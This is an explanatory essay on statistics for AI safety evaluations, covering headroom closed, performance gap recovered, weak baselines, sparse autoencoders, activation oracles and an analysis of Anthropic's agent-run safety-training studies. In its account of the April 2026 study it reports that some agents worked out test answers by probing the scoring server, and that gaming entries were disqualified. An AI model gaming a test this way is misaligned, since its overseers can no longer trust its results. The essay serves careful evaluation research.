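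The geometric mean penalises a method that does poorly on one of the tests. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) uses it for that reason: if a method fails to improve on one test, its overall score is zero. The paper's headline results, between 26% and 96% of headroom closed, are geometric means with a ceiling of 1. The drawback is that the geometric mean is very sensitive to small numbers. For results of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.63 and the geometric mean is 0.43. If the third result were 0.01, the arithmetic mean would fall only to 0.60, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.20, even though the change from 0.1 to 0.01 could easily be noise. The geometric mean is also harder to explain, because 0.43 is not the share of any particular gap.

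The result also depends on whether the developer averages across tests before or after computing the share of headroom closed. Suppose a tool raises one score from 50% to 60% and another from 98% to 99%. It closes 20% of the headroom on the first test and 50% on the second, an average of 35%. A developer who averages the scores first gets a baseline of 74% and a result of 79.5%, which closes 21% of the headroom. Averaging the shares gives the single point gained near the ceiling more weight than the ten points gained further down. Readers can work out any of these averages if the developer publishes the baseline and score for each test.

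### Putting an interval on the ratio

Headroom closed is uncertain because both the score and the baseline are. The simplest way to combine the two uncertainties is the bootstrap, which *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a paper on software for testing language models, describes for ordinary scores. The tester draws 500 prompts at random from the 500 in the test, replacing each one after drawing it, so some appear several times and others not at all. The tester then computes the baseline, the score and the headroom closed on those prompts, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the values for headroom closed form the interval. The tester must score both systems on the same prompts in each draw, because the interval depends on how often they fail on the same prompts.

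If the new tool stops ten prompts that the keyword filter missed and misses none that the filter stopped, the interval around its 20% is roughly 9% to 32%. If it stops 40 that the filter missed but misses 30 that the filter stopped, the interval widens to roughly −16% to 46%.

The claim that 60% comes from the unprotected model is firmer. A filter in front of a model can't undo the model's own refusals, so if the model behaves the same way each time, the filter can only increase the number of prompts stopped. Under that assumption, the interval is about 50% to 70%.

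There is also a formula, known as the delta method, that avoids the repeated draws. *KBF* (2026), a paper on detecting when an online service has secretly swapped one AI model for another, applies it to a ratio of averages. For headroom closed, it gives a standard error of

√[ Σ(dᵢ − R·gᵢ)² / (n(n − 1)) ] / ḡ

Here R is the headroom closed, n is the number of prompts, dᵢ is the tool's result on prompt i minus the baseline's, gᵢ is the ceiling minus the baseline's result, and ḡ is the average of the gᵢ. In the second case above, the standard error is 0.15 and the interval runs from −9% to 49%. This interval differs from the bootstrap interval because the formula assumes errors are equally likely in both directions, which is not quite true of a ratio.

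Both methods fail when the baseline is too close to the ceiling. If a baseline system stops 49 of 50 prompts, about 36% of the bootstrap draws will contain no failures, and in those draws the tester will have to divide by zero. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even for a single score, bootstrap intervals become erratic when samples are small and rates are very high or low. The paper adds equal numbers of imaginary successes and failures before drawing, which steadies the interval but pulls it towards 50%. When the headroom is this small, a developer would do better to report the difference in points, which needs no division.

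### Performance gap recovered

AI training researchers often call headroom closed "performance gap recovered", or PGR. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) to study how people might supervise AI models much more capable than themselves. They used a small model to stand in for the human supervisor and a large model to stand in for the AI.

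The experiment has three steps. The researchers first train the small model on correct answers and use it to label new examples, which it does with some mistakes. They then train the large model, the student, on those flawed labels. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct labels to see what it can do with good supervision. The small model's score is the floor and the last model's score is the ceiling:

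PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 for a student that reproduces its supervisor's answers, mistakes included, and 1 for a student that does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. On a set of 22 language tasks, the largest student with the weakest supervisor had a median PGR of about 0.25. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 0.8 by rewarding the student for keeping its confident predictions when they differed from the supervisor's labels. On the task closest to real safety training, predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, ordinary training gave a PGR of only about 0.1.

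*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, still uses the formula. The formula's ceiling is a measured score, so it has sampling error and also varies from one training run to the next. Drawing new test questions captures only the sampling error, so researchers have to train the models several times to capture the variation between runs.

The ceiling can also be very low. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), one of the ceiling models solved 7.4% of the problems on a test of grade-school mathematics, so a student with a perfect PGR would have failed more than 92% of them. On some other tests in the paper, the weak model beat the ceiling, so the gap was negative and the researchers treated PGR as invalid. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the experiment with open models on 25 datasets. On four of them, the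 supervisor, student and ceiling all had an AUROC above 0.999, so there was practically no gap to recover, and the group left those datasets out of its later results.

Burns and colleagues also showed how a researcher could raise PGR without a better method. When they stopped training at the moment the student did best on the true test labels, PGR on the language tasks was 15 points higher than at the end of training and 10 points higher than with a stopping rule that used only the weak labels. They called stopping on the true labels "cheating" and did not count it as a valid method. Tuning a detector's cut-off on the test data introduces the same bias.

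They were also careful with the ceiling. On the chatbot task, extra training without labels improved the student, but it also improved models trained on correct labels. They therefore gave the ceiling model the same extra training, and PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 points. The improvement would have looked larger with the old ceiling.

A positive PGR doesn't prove that the training helped, because the floor is the supervisor's score rather than the student's score before training. On chess puzzles, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no puzzle training.

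PGR is also awkward for comparing supervisors. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found that differences in PGR between weak models gave no useful insight, and used accuracy in its main text. This is probably because the floor differs between supervisors. If the ceiling is 80% and a student reaches 75%, its PGR is 0.75 with a supervisor that scores 60% but 0.5 with one that scores 70%.

Even a PGR of 1 shows only that the student is right as often as the ceiling model, and the two may fail on different questions. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) makes a similar point about correcting test scores when a model has already seen the questions in training. If a correction leaves half the results too high and half too low by the same amount, the average is exactly right although every result is wrong. PGR counts all errors equally, but in weak-to-strong training it can matter a great deal which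 questions the student gets wrong. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines students that are confidently wrong in their supervisor's blind spots, where the supervisor is least able to notice.

### Anthropic's study of April 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic used PGR to compare human researchers with AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a weak teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, both from the open Qwen family. The models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23.

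Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then took over, each with its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague direction to explore. They proposed methods, trained models, shared results on a forum and sent their predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After five more days and 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000, they reached a PGR of 0.97.

Both results used the same teacher, student and test, so they had the same floor and ceiling. PGR therefore shows clearly that the agents' best method gained about four times as much over the weak teacher as the researchers' best did, whatever the underlying accuracies were. It also shows clearly that the agents' method came close to what the student achieved with correct labels.

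It doesn't convey how large the gain was. Wen and colleagues give their results as ratios and do not state the accuracies in their text. Two invented pairs of floors and ceilings show how much this leaves open:

| Weak teacher | Ceiling | Accuracy at PGR 0.23 | Accuracy at PGR 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 64.6% | 79.4% |
| 70% | 74% | 70.9% | 73.9% |

The agents' lead would be almost 15 points in the first case and 3 in the second. Wen and colleagues say they picked two models with a substantial gap between them, so the first figure is probably closer to the truth.

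A smaller gap also means that luck could have raised PGR more. The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set in effect became tuning data. Some agents trained from many random starting points and kept the one that scored best. If such choices inflated accuracy by one point, they would add 0.05 to PGR with a 20-point gap and 0.25 with a 4-point gap. Some agents also worked out individual test answers by changing a prediction and watching whether the PGR went up. Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), says that the team detected and disqualified entries that gamed the test, but disqualification doesn't remove the advantage of picking the best of many legitimate scores.

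Tests on new material are better evidence. The researchers applied the agents' two leading methods to two other tasks, judging whether answers to mathematics problems were right and whether computer code was correct. They could adjust the methods' settings but not the methods themselves. The better method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where the best human-tuned result was about half as high. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. It relied heavily on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code. The 0.94 makes it unlikely that luck on the chat test explains most of the agents' success, but the coding results show that the 0.97 doesn't carry over to every task.

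The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a model Anthropic sold to customers, using the company's own training system. The gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. Anthropic says this was a test of the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also reported that the best method had failed to transfer. But Wen and colleagues say it was a different method, which estimates how often the weak teacher is wrong on each kind of example and corrects the labels accordingly. That method had a PGR of 0.78 on the original task. If Wen and colleagues are right, nobody reported a production test of the method that scored 0.97.

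Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked Sonnet 4 for its preferences too crudely, by making it choose reply A or reply B without reasoning first. The disappointing result may therefore be weak evidence about the method. The result is also in different units from the rest of the study, and readers can't convert it to a PGR because the researchers give no floor or ceiling for Sonnet 4. Without those, a gain of half a point could be half of a one-point gap or a fortieth of a 20-point gap.

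## What does a missing or weak baseline hide?

Any claim that a safety tool works is a comparison, even when the developer mentions only the tool. In the invented example, the company had scores for the model alone and for its old keyword filter. Suppose it had also tried four other alternatives on the same prompts, and had counted the harmless prompts that each one blocked:

| What the company tests | Harmful prompts stopped | Harmless prompts blocked |
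|---|---|---|
| New tool | 92% | 6% |
| Model alone | 80% | 2% |
| Rule that refuses everything | 100% | 100% |
| Keyword filter | 90% | 5% |
| Best earlier filter, tuned with equal care | 93% | 6% |
| Human moderators | 97% | 2% |
| Newer model with no added tool | 94% | 3% |

The comparison with the model alone shows that the tool does something, but any filter that blocks extra prompts will also pass this test.

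A rule that refuses every prompt stops more harmful prompts than the new tool, so the column for harmful prompts means little without the one for harmless prompts. Blocking 6% of prompts at random is a more informative baseline. It would raise the share of harmful prompts stopped from 80% to only about 81%, so the new tool must be recognising harmful prompts, not just blocking more of everything.

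Comparing the new tool with a simple keyword filter shows what the customer gets for the extra cost and complexity. The new tool stops ten more harmful prompts out of 500, but it also blocks five more harmless ones.

Comparing the new tool with the best earlier filter shows whether it is better, and in this case it isn't. The comparison is fair only if both tools get equal tuning. If the company picks the best of 20 versions of its own tool but runs the earlier filter once at its default settings, its tool can score higher by luck alone.

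A baseline of human moderators shows how much better a careful person would do, although their score depends on their expertise and how much time they have. Developers also use human baselines in model reports to judge how dangerous a model's abilities are.

The newer model stops 94% with nothing added, so a customer about to upgrade may not need the tool unless it also improves the newer model.

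*Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another comparison, called an ablation, in which researchers remove part of a tool to see whether it was helping. An ablation can show that every part contributes to the tool's score, but a much simpler tool might still score just as well.

### Absent, unnamed and under-tuned baselines

An absent baseline is easy to spot. "Blocks 92% of harmful requests" doesn't have one, and a reader can at least ask for it.

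Some developers report a comparison without naming the baseline. "Cuts harmful answers by 60%" is true of the new tool when it is compared with the model alone, but the cut is only 20% when it is compared with the keyword filter. "Outperforms existing filters" is even vaguer, because the reader doesn't know which filters, or which versions of them, the developer tested.

A developer can also name a respectable baseline but run it badly, for example by using the keyword filter with a word list that is two years out of date. Readers can't easily detect this because the results table looks complete. They would have to rerun the baseline or find a better score for it published elsewhere.

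### Weak baselines in machine learning research

Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers on graph learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with networks such as molecules or citations between papers. Ritzert then compared the scores that different papers reported for the same methods on the same datasets. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method had a score significantly below one that another paper had already published for it.

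That figure probably overstates the problem. If a method really performs equally well in two papers, it still has about a 2.5% chance of looking significantly worse in the second. A paper with 20 independent comparisons would have about a 40% chance of at least one such false alarm, and Ritzert did not correct for this. When neither paper gave a standard deviation, Ritzert counted any difference as significant. The best of several published scores is also likely to be partly due to luck.

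Chance is a poor explanation for some of the other results. On the worst dataset, 29.6% of individual scores were below the best published value. Ritzert also calculated what would happen if each method's published score replaced the one in the paper. In 38.5% of cases, this would close at least half the gap to the best score on record for any method, which could erase much of a new method's apparent lead. The problem was smaller for a group of datasets with a public leaderboard, where authors can easily look up a strong score.

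Graph learning also has a simple baseline, a plain neural network that ignores the connections in the graph. On one small dataset, the best known result for this network beat every graph method in 57.3% of the papers. Some of those papers were published before that result was available, but their authors could have run the network themselves.

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes similar findings elsewhere. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) examined 76 papers on partial differential equations, each of which reported that machine learning solved the equations faster than standard numerical methods do. Sixty of the papers understated how well the standard methods perform.

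Chandak and colleagues (2025) re-examined seven papers that claimed to improve language models' reasoning with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. The papers' scores for the models before training were well below those others had reported. When Chandak and colleagues made the comparison themselves, they did not find the claimed improvements.

A low starting score can be an honest mistake. Stoltz and colleagues mention two possible causes, the exact wording of the prompt and scoring software that fails to recognise correct answers. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems but writes a quarter of its correct answers in a format the software can't read, so it scores 45%. After training, it solves 61% and always uses the right format. Its score rises by 16 points, but only one of those points comes from better reasoning.

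Ellington and colleagues tried building the missing baselines automatically. They took 36 prediction tasks from studies in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, each of which had introduced a new deep learning model (a large neural network). They gave the data to an AI agent running Claude Opus 5 and asked for a reasonable baseline, with a limit of 30 minutes' computing time and no ready-trained models. They repeated this five times per task and calculated

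(automatic baseline − trivial predictor) / (published model − trivial predictor)

The trivial predictor gives a fixed answer, such as the most common category, or follows a fixed rule. The automatic baselines covered a median of 95.5% and a mean of 85.7% of the gap between the trivial predictor and the published model, using the formula for headroom closed with the published model as the ceiling. On 12 of the 36 tasks, the typical attempt equalled or beat the published model.

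The 95.5% is measured from a trivial predictor, which is a very low starting point, so it doesn't show that the published models added almost nothing. If the trivial predictor scores 50% and the published model scores 90%, a baseline that covers 95.5% of the gap scores 88.2%. That is 18% more errors than the published model makes, which could matter a great deal in medicine. The 12 cases where the published model tied with or lost to the baseline are stronger evidence against the published models, although some of the reconstructed tasks may differ from the originals.

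Not all of the baselines were simple, since 47 of the 157 programs that produced a score used a neural network library. On most tasks the agent could also read the published score, though not the test answers. Seeing the score probably made little difference. In a separate experiment on nine tasks, Ellington and colleagues removed the documentation that contained the scores, and the median share was 88% with the text of the original paper and 82% without it.

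Since each attempt needs so little computing time, reviewers and customers could use the same approach on safety tools. If an agent can take half an hour to build a filter that nearly matches a commercial one, the customer should know that before buying.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple methods

AI safety researchers have run this kind of check on sparse autoencoders, one of their most popular tools. Many interpretability researchers hoped these would help them work out what a model is doing from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a list of many thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as baseball or deception. Researchers could then detect the concept by watching its feature, or steer the model by turning the feature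 up or down.

Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so researchers mostly judged autoencoders by indirect measures, such as how accurately they reproduced the model's activations. In 2025, three groups compared autoencoders with simpler methods on practical tasks.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for detecting and steering concepts on two of Google's open Gemma models, using sets of 500 concepts. For detection, each method had to identify the texts that contained a concept. For steering, it had to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary requests. An AI judge rated each answer from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, relevance and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that used the concept but was rated zero for relevance or fluency scored zero overall.

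| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (asking a model in words) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a common way to fine-tune a model) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (Wu and colleagues' new method) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its existing description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

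The difference in means is a very simple method. It takes the average activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. It beat the standard autoencoder on both tasks. Even a classifier that only counted words, without using the model's internals, was much better than the autoencoder at detection, although it may have relied on quirks of the AI-written test texts.

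The detection comparison favoured the simple methods, which learned from labelled examples while the autoencoder relied on automatic descriptions of its features, many of them poor. When Wu and colleagues used the same examples to choose the best feature, the autoencoder's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the others. Its steering score did not improve. Poor descriptions therefore seem to explain most of the detection gap but not the steering gap.

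Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute the steering result. They matched autoencoder features to the topic tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several sites' tags, the autoencoders steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but still less well than prompting.

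Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from *AxBench*, which used different concepts. When they reran prompting on their own tags, it scored higher than it had in *AxBench*, possibly because the tags were simpler. LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Their study makes a good case that *AxBench* underrated autoencoders, but they would have to run LoRA on the same tags to show that autoencoders and LoRA perform equally well.

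In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked whether autoencoders would help someone who already had other methods. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and trained five ordinary kinds of classifier on a model's activations. For each task, they picked the classifier that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They then added classifiers built on autoencoder features to the pool and repeated the selection.

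Adding autoencoder classifiers to the methods available for each task slightly lowered the average test score, even though they had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks. Having more methods to choose from made it more likely that a worse one would be chosen by chance. A researcher who counted those 14 validation wins could have reported that autoencoders were the best choice for one task in eight. The autoencoders also didn't help when training data were scarce or unbalanced. When training data were mislabelled or test material was unfamiliar, ordinary logistic regression did better on average.

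*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, written by the study's two lead authors, describes a pattern in which autoencoders looked promising until the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline. In one experiment, they let the autoencoder classifiers use information from the whole text, while the ordinary ones still used only the end of it. The autoencoders' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, then fell to 8.7% when the researchers built an ordinary classifier that could also use the whole text. They had come close to publishing a more favourable result, and few readers would have objected to the earlier baseline because it was a standard method.

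Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, chose a task closer to what a real safety tool would do, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained detectors on some jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) and tested them on others. A linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Detectors built on a single autoencoder feature failed to fit even the training data. Those built on about 20 features fitted it well but did worse than the probe on new jailbreaks. The team scaled back its research on autoencoders, citing the other groups' negative results as well as its own.

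The test put the autoencoders at a disadvantage in two ways. The linear probe was almost perfect, so they could at best have tied with it. The probe had also benefited from the autoencoders. By inspecting autoencoder features, Smith and colleagues noticed that only the harmless examples contained questions, and they removed this and other accidental clues from the data. Otherwise the probe might have learned to look for question marks. They acknowledge this advantage, but think they could have found the clues without autoencoders, given more time.

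### What defenders of autoencoders replied

Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat a linear probe at this kind of task. A probe needs labelled examples, and Smith and colleagues had thousands. Marks expects interpretability to be most useful when nobody can collect the right examples. For example, a developer may be unable to find cases that show whether a model gives its own view of the correct answer or the answer its human overseers believe. Someone who could read the model's features might still be able to tell.

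Smith and colleagues partly agreed, and said they had become less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should win. A team member replied to Marks that they had based the decision on several failures, and that the few successes seemed "niche and contrived". He or she argued that good uses should have been easier to find if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped.

In one of Marks's own successes, Marks and colleagues used interpretable features to remove gender bias from a classifier of people's biographies, without any data that isolated gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later proved to be a strong baseline. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than it looked, but still thinks that harder versions would need interpretability. That may be right, but nobody in the exchange had yet tested it on such tasks.

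The 113-task study offers a more modest defence of autoencoders. Simpler methods eventually matched their ability to find faults in datasets, but the work was considerably easier with the autoencoders and their existing software. A comparison of final accuracy misses this advantage, though a test with a time limit might show it.

The debate left open whether the features correspond to real concepts at all. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, approached this with something like a placebo. They trained autoencoders in which one component stayed at or near its random starting values, and compared them with fully trained ones on the usual tests:

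| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in reproducing activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

An autoencoder's score of 0.90 for descriptions looks like much weaker evidence that it has found real concepts when a partly random one scores 0.87 than when it is reported alone. The partly random autoencoder isn't a pure placebo, because its other components trained normally and, in one version, the "random" component could move a fair distance from where it started. Korznikov and colleagues draw the narrower conclusion that these tests can't certify that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

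Their experiment with artificial data is more direct, because they knew the right answer. They built data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

### Activation oracles

Other researchers have instead tried activation oracles, which are language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. In Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, an oracle could recover secret words from the activations of a model that had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it.

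An oracle needs to be compared with a language model that sees the same text but not the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) made this comparison for tools that describe activations in words, and found that a model without the activations could do well on a commonly used task. A correct answer on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the tool has read anything from inside the model.

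*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports the same difficulty with oracles. Oracles train largely by predicting the words near a given activation, so they can reconstruct and paraphrase the nearby text. The researchers call this "text inversion" and found that it explained many apparent successes. The oracles' other answers were often too vague to be wrong, and when the researchers asked for details, the oracles made them up. The team's forum post, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, adds that the oracles did show some signal on tasks similar to their training.

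Oracles are also easy to under-tune when they serve as the baseline. In an appendix, the original paper, *Activation Oracles* (2025), compares two settings on the secret-word task. Oracles trained on only one of the datasets found the word 4.4% of the time when given activations from the whole prompt, and 21.6% of the time when given activations from a single well-chosen position. Anyone comparing a new method with these oracles could cut the baseline's accuracy to about a fifth by choosing the wrong setting, and still name the baseline correctly.

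In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) made four changes to how the oracles are trained. They describe the gains in capability as "marginal", although the oracles became considerably more pleasant to use. They also published a set of tests, AObench, partly because text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate.

The choice of starting model can also make an oracle look better than it is. Developers had usually built an oracle from a normal model and then used it to examine versions with a planted quirk. In *Activation Oracles significantly underperform without a safe base model* (2026), Fornasiere and colleagues built oracles from small models that already had the quirk. According to MINT Research's account of the study, an oracle built from a normal model detected a fixation on Italian food with about 0.65 accuracy, compared with 0.19 for one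 built from a model that shared the fixation. For a fixation on submarines, the figures were about 0.69 and 0.03. The lower figures are the relevant ones when a developer has no clean version to build from, which may happen if a model acquires an unwanted behavior early in training.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

A safety score can also improve because the model has become better at nearly everything. Ren and colleagues (2024) used the term "safetywashing" for developers presenting this general progress as progress in safety. They combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a capability score, then calculated how strongly that score correlated with results on each safety benchmark across many models. Some benchmarks, including a well-known test of common misconceptions, correlated strongly with capability. Others did not, and more capable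 models did worse on tests of dangerous knowledge.

When scores on a safety benchmark rise with capability, the natural baseline is the score that an equally capable model would get without the safety method. Suppose that models without a new kind of safety training gain 3 points on a safety test for every 10 points of capability. A company releases a model with this training that is 10 points more capable than its last one and scores 4 points higher on the safety test. The capability gain would account for about 3 of those points, so only about 1 is evidence for the training.

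A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users, whatever the reason. The correlation doesn't show what caused the improvement, because the companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training. A developer can measure the effect of a safety method by training the same model with and without it. The correlation is more useful for deciding what to work on, since a problem that shrinks as models improve needs less dedicated research than one that doesn't.

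Some safety problems seem to persist in capable models. The six models Gringras tested did much worse on sycophancy than on common misconceptions. But the scores are on different scales and come from only a few similar models, so they can't show how either problem changes with capability.

In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. One thought companies often develop and publicise benchmarks as part of a public relations campaign, and another worried that benchmarks give developers "a false sense" of safety. The interviewees in industry said their safety evaluations relied on simulated attacks, user logs and feedback instead of published benchmarks. Five people can't represent the field, and the interviews didn't test whether safety scores follow capability. But if these accounts are typical, outsiders are judging models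 by scores that developers don't use to make decisions.

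## How does one published result fare under these checks?

The study by Chen and colleagues, which Anthropic published on 28 August 2026, is a good test case because it reports the share of headroom closed, compares the result with human work and describes its methods in detail. Claude agents devised training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models. Their best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the headroom between a model's score before the new training and a perfect score, which Anthropic calls the "safety gap".

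### How the study worked

For each kind of misbehaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a method, wrote the code and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result where all five agents could see it, then the agents tried again. Nine of the ten runs produced 151 to 221 methods each, and the tenth, on reward hacking, produced 44.

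The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the headroom closed on three to five public benchmarks of about 200 test examples each. Chen and colleagues hid one more benchmark per failure from the agents. They also ran audits with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model improvises conversations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the worst of it from 1 (safest) to 10. A method counted only if the trained model passed a capability check covering general knowledge, grade-school mathematics and following instructions.

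| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
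| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Deception | Contradicts its own stated belief under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
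| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |

### How the choice of models affects the percentages

Chen and colleagues used a model for a given failure only if its starting score on every benchmark was between 0.05 and 0.9, where 1 is perfect. Among the models that qualified, they picked the one with the most room to improve. They wanted to work on failures that a model actually has, and they excluded models that scored near zero because those models may be unable to do the task.

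This choice makes the percentages more stable, because an error in the baseline affects them less when the baseline is further from the ceiling. It also introduces a small upward bias, because the lowest measured score is partly due to bad luck. Suppose five models all have a true baseline of 50% on three benchmarks of 200 examples. The lowest of their measured averages would be about 2.4 points too low. With that measurement as the baseline, a method that truly closes 50% of the headroom would appear to close about 52%.

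A bigger limitation is that the percentages describe favourable cases. When a model behaves worse than others of its size, better behaviour is already known to be possible at that size. A method might close much less of the gap in a model that already behaves fairly well. Chen and colleagues did apply their chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and the improvement on the hidden benchmarks persisted. That is good evidence that the methods work beyond the models the agents practised on, although the largest model tested had only 14 billion parameters.

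Other choices made the percentages lower. On sycophancy, the best method closed 68% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33% on another. The geometric mean across all three benchmarks was 26%, so the method must have closed about 8% on the third. An ordinary average would have been about 36%.

Using 1 as the ceiling probably lowers them too. The researchers checked about 25 examples for wrong labels before accepting a benchmark. Finding no errors in 25 examples is compatible with an error rate of up to about 11%, so a perfect score may be impossible on some benchmarks.

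Each headline figure also comes from a single run. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of the agents' working environment, the sycophancy result ranged from 17% to 29%, but they caution that repeating the same run can change the result by more than these differences. The sycophancy figure could therefore easily have been several points higher or lower. For deception, Anthropic reports an average of 85% over several runs, close to the 82% in the table.

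### Hidden benchmarks and audits

The 26% to 96% figures come from the benchmarks on which the agents were trying to improve scores. The agents never saw the test questions, but Chen and colleagues' conclusion that an agent "cannot overfit a benchmark" is too strong. The agents saw every method's score and kept the best, which rewards luck as well as quality. They also knew the benchmarks' names, and the benchmarks are public. In ten cases, an agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format.

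The hidden benchmarks are a better test. The top method for each failure beat the original model on all ten. Eight of the ten came from a different dataset or used a different kind of task. The other two, for power seeking and privacy violation, were each a separate part of a benchmark the agents were already working on, so success there is weaker evidence.

Another experiment suggests that even a good score on a different dataset can mislead. Chen and colleagues had a team of agents work on a single prompt-injection benchmark, and its best method closed 71% of the headroom there. The method closed only 2% on a second prompt-injection test and made the model worse on a third (−12%). Yet it closed 69% on the benchmark that the main study used as its hidden test for prompt injection, so a narrow fix could have passed that test. The main study guards against this by requiring progress on several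 benchmarks at once, and the failed experiment supports that requirement.

The audits are the most independent evidence, because the researchers chose no method on the basis of its audit score. The selected methods made the models safer for almost every failure and length of conversation. For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower down the rankings:

| Method audited | Deception (1 is safest) | Prompt injection (1 is safest) |
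|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| One-tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| The selected method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The headroom formula also applies to these scores. On prompt injection, the selected method closed 6.6 of the 7.7 points between the original model and the safest score, or 86%, slightly more than the 79% on the benchmarks. On deception it closed 1.8 of 6.5 points, or 28%, against 82% on the benchmarks. Some difference is expected because the auditor invents new situations and the judge rates the worst moment of a conversation. Even so, the 82% is badly misleading if taken to mean that the model had mostly stopped deceiving people.

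On deception, the selected method also did no better than one from the middle of the ranking. The agents' later progress on the benchmarks may have added little real safety. Chen and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it open because they audited only four methods for each of two failures.

### The comparison with human researchers

Anthropic's announcement compares the agents' 85% on deception with 20% for human researchers. The 85% is the average of the best results from several runs, each of which tried many methods. The 20% is the average of all six human ideas.

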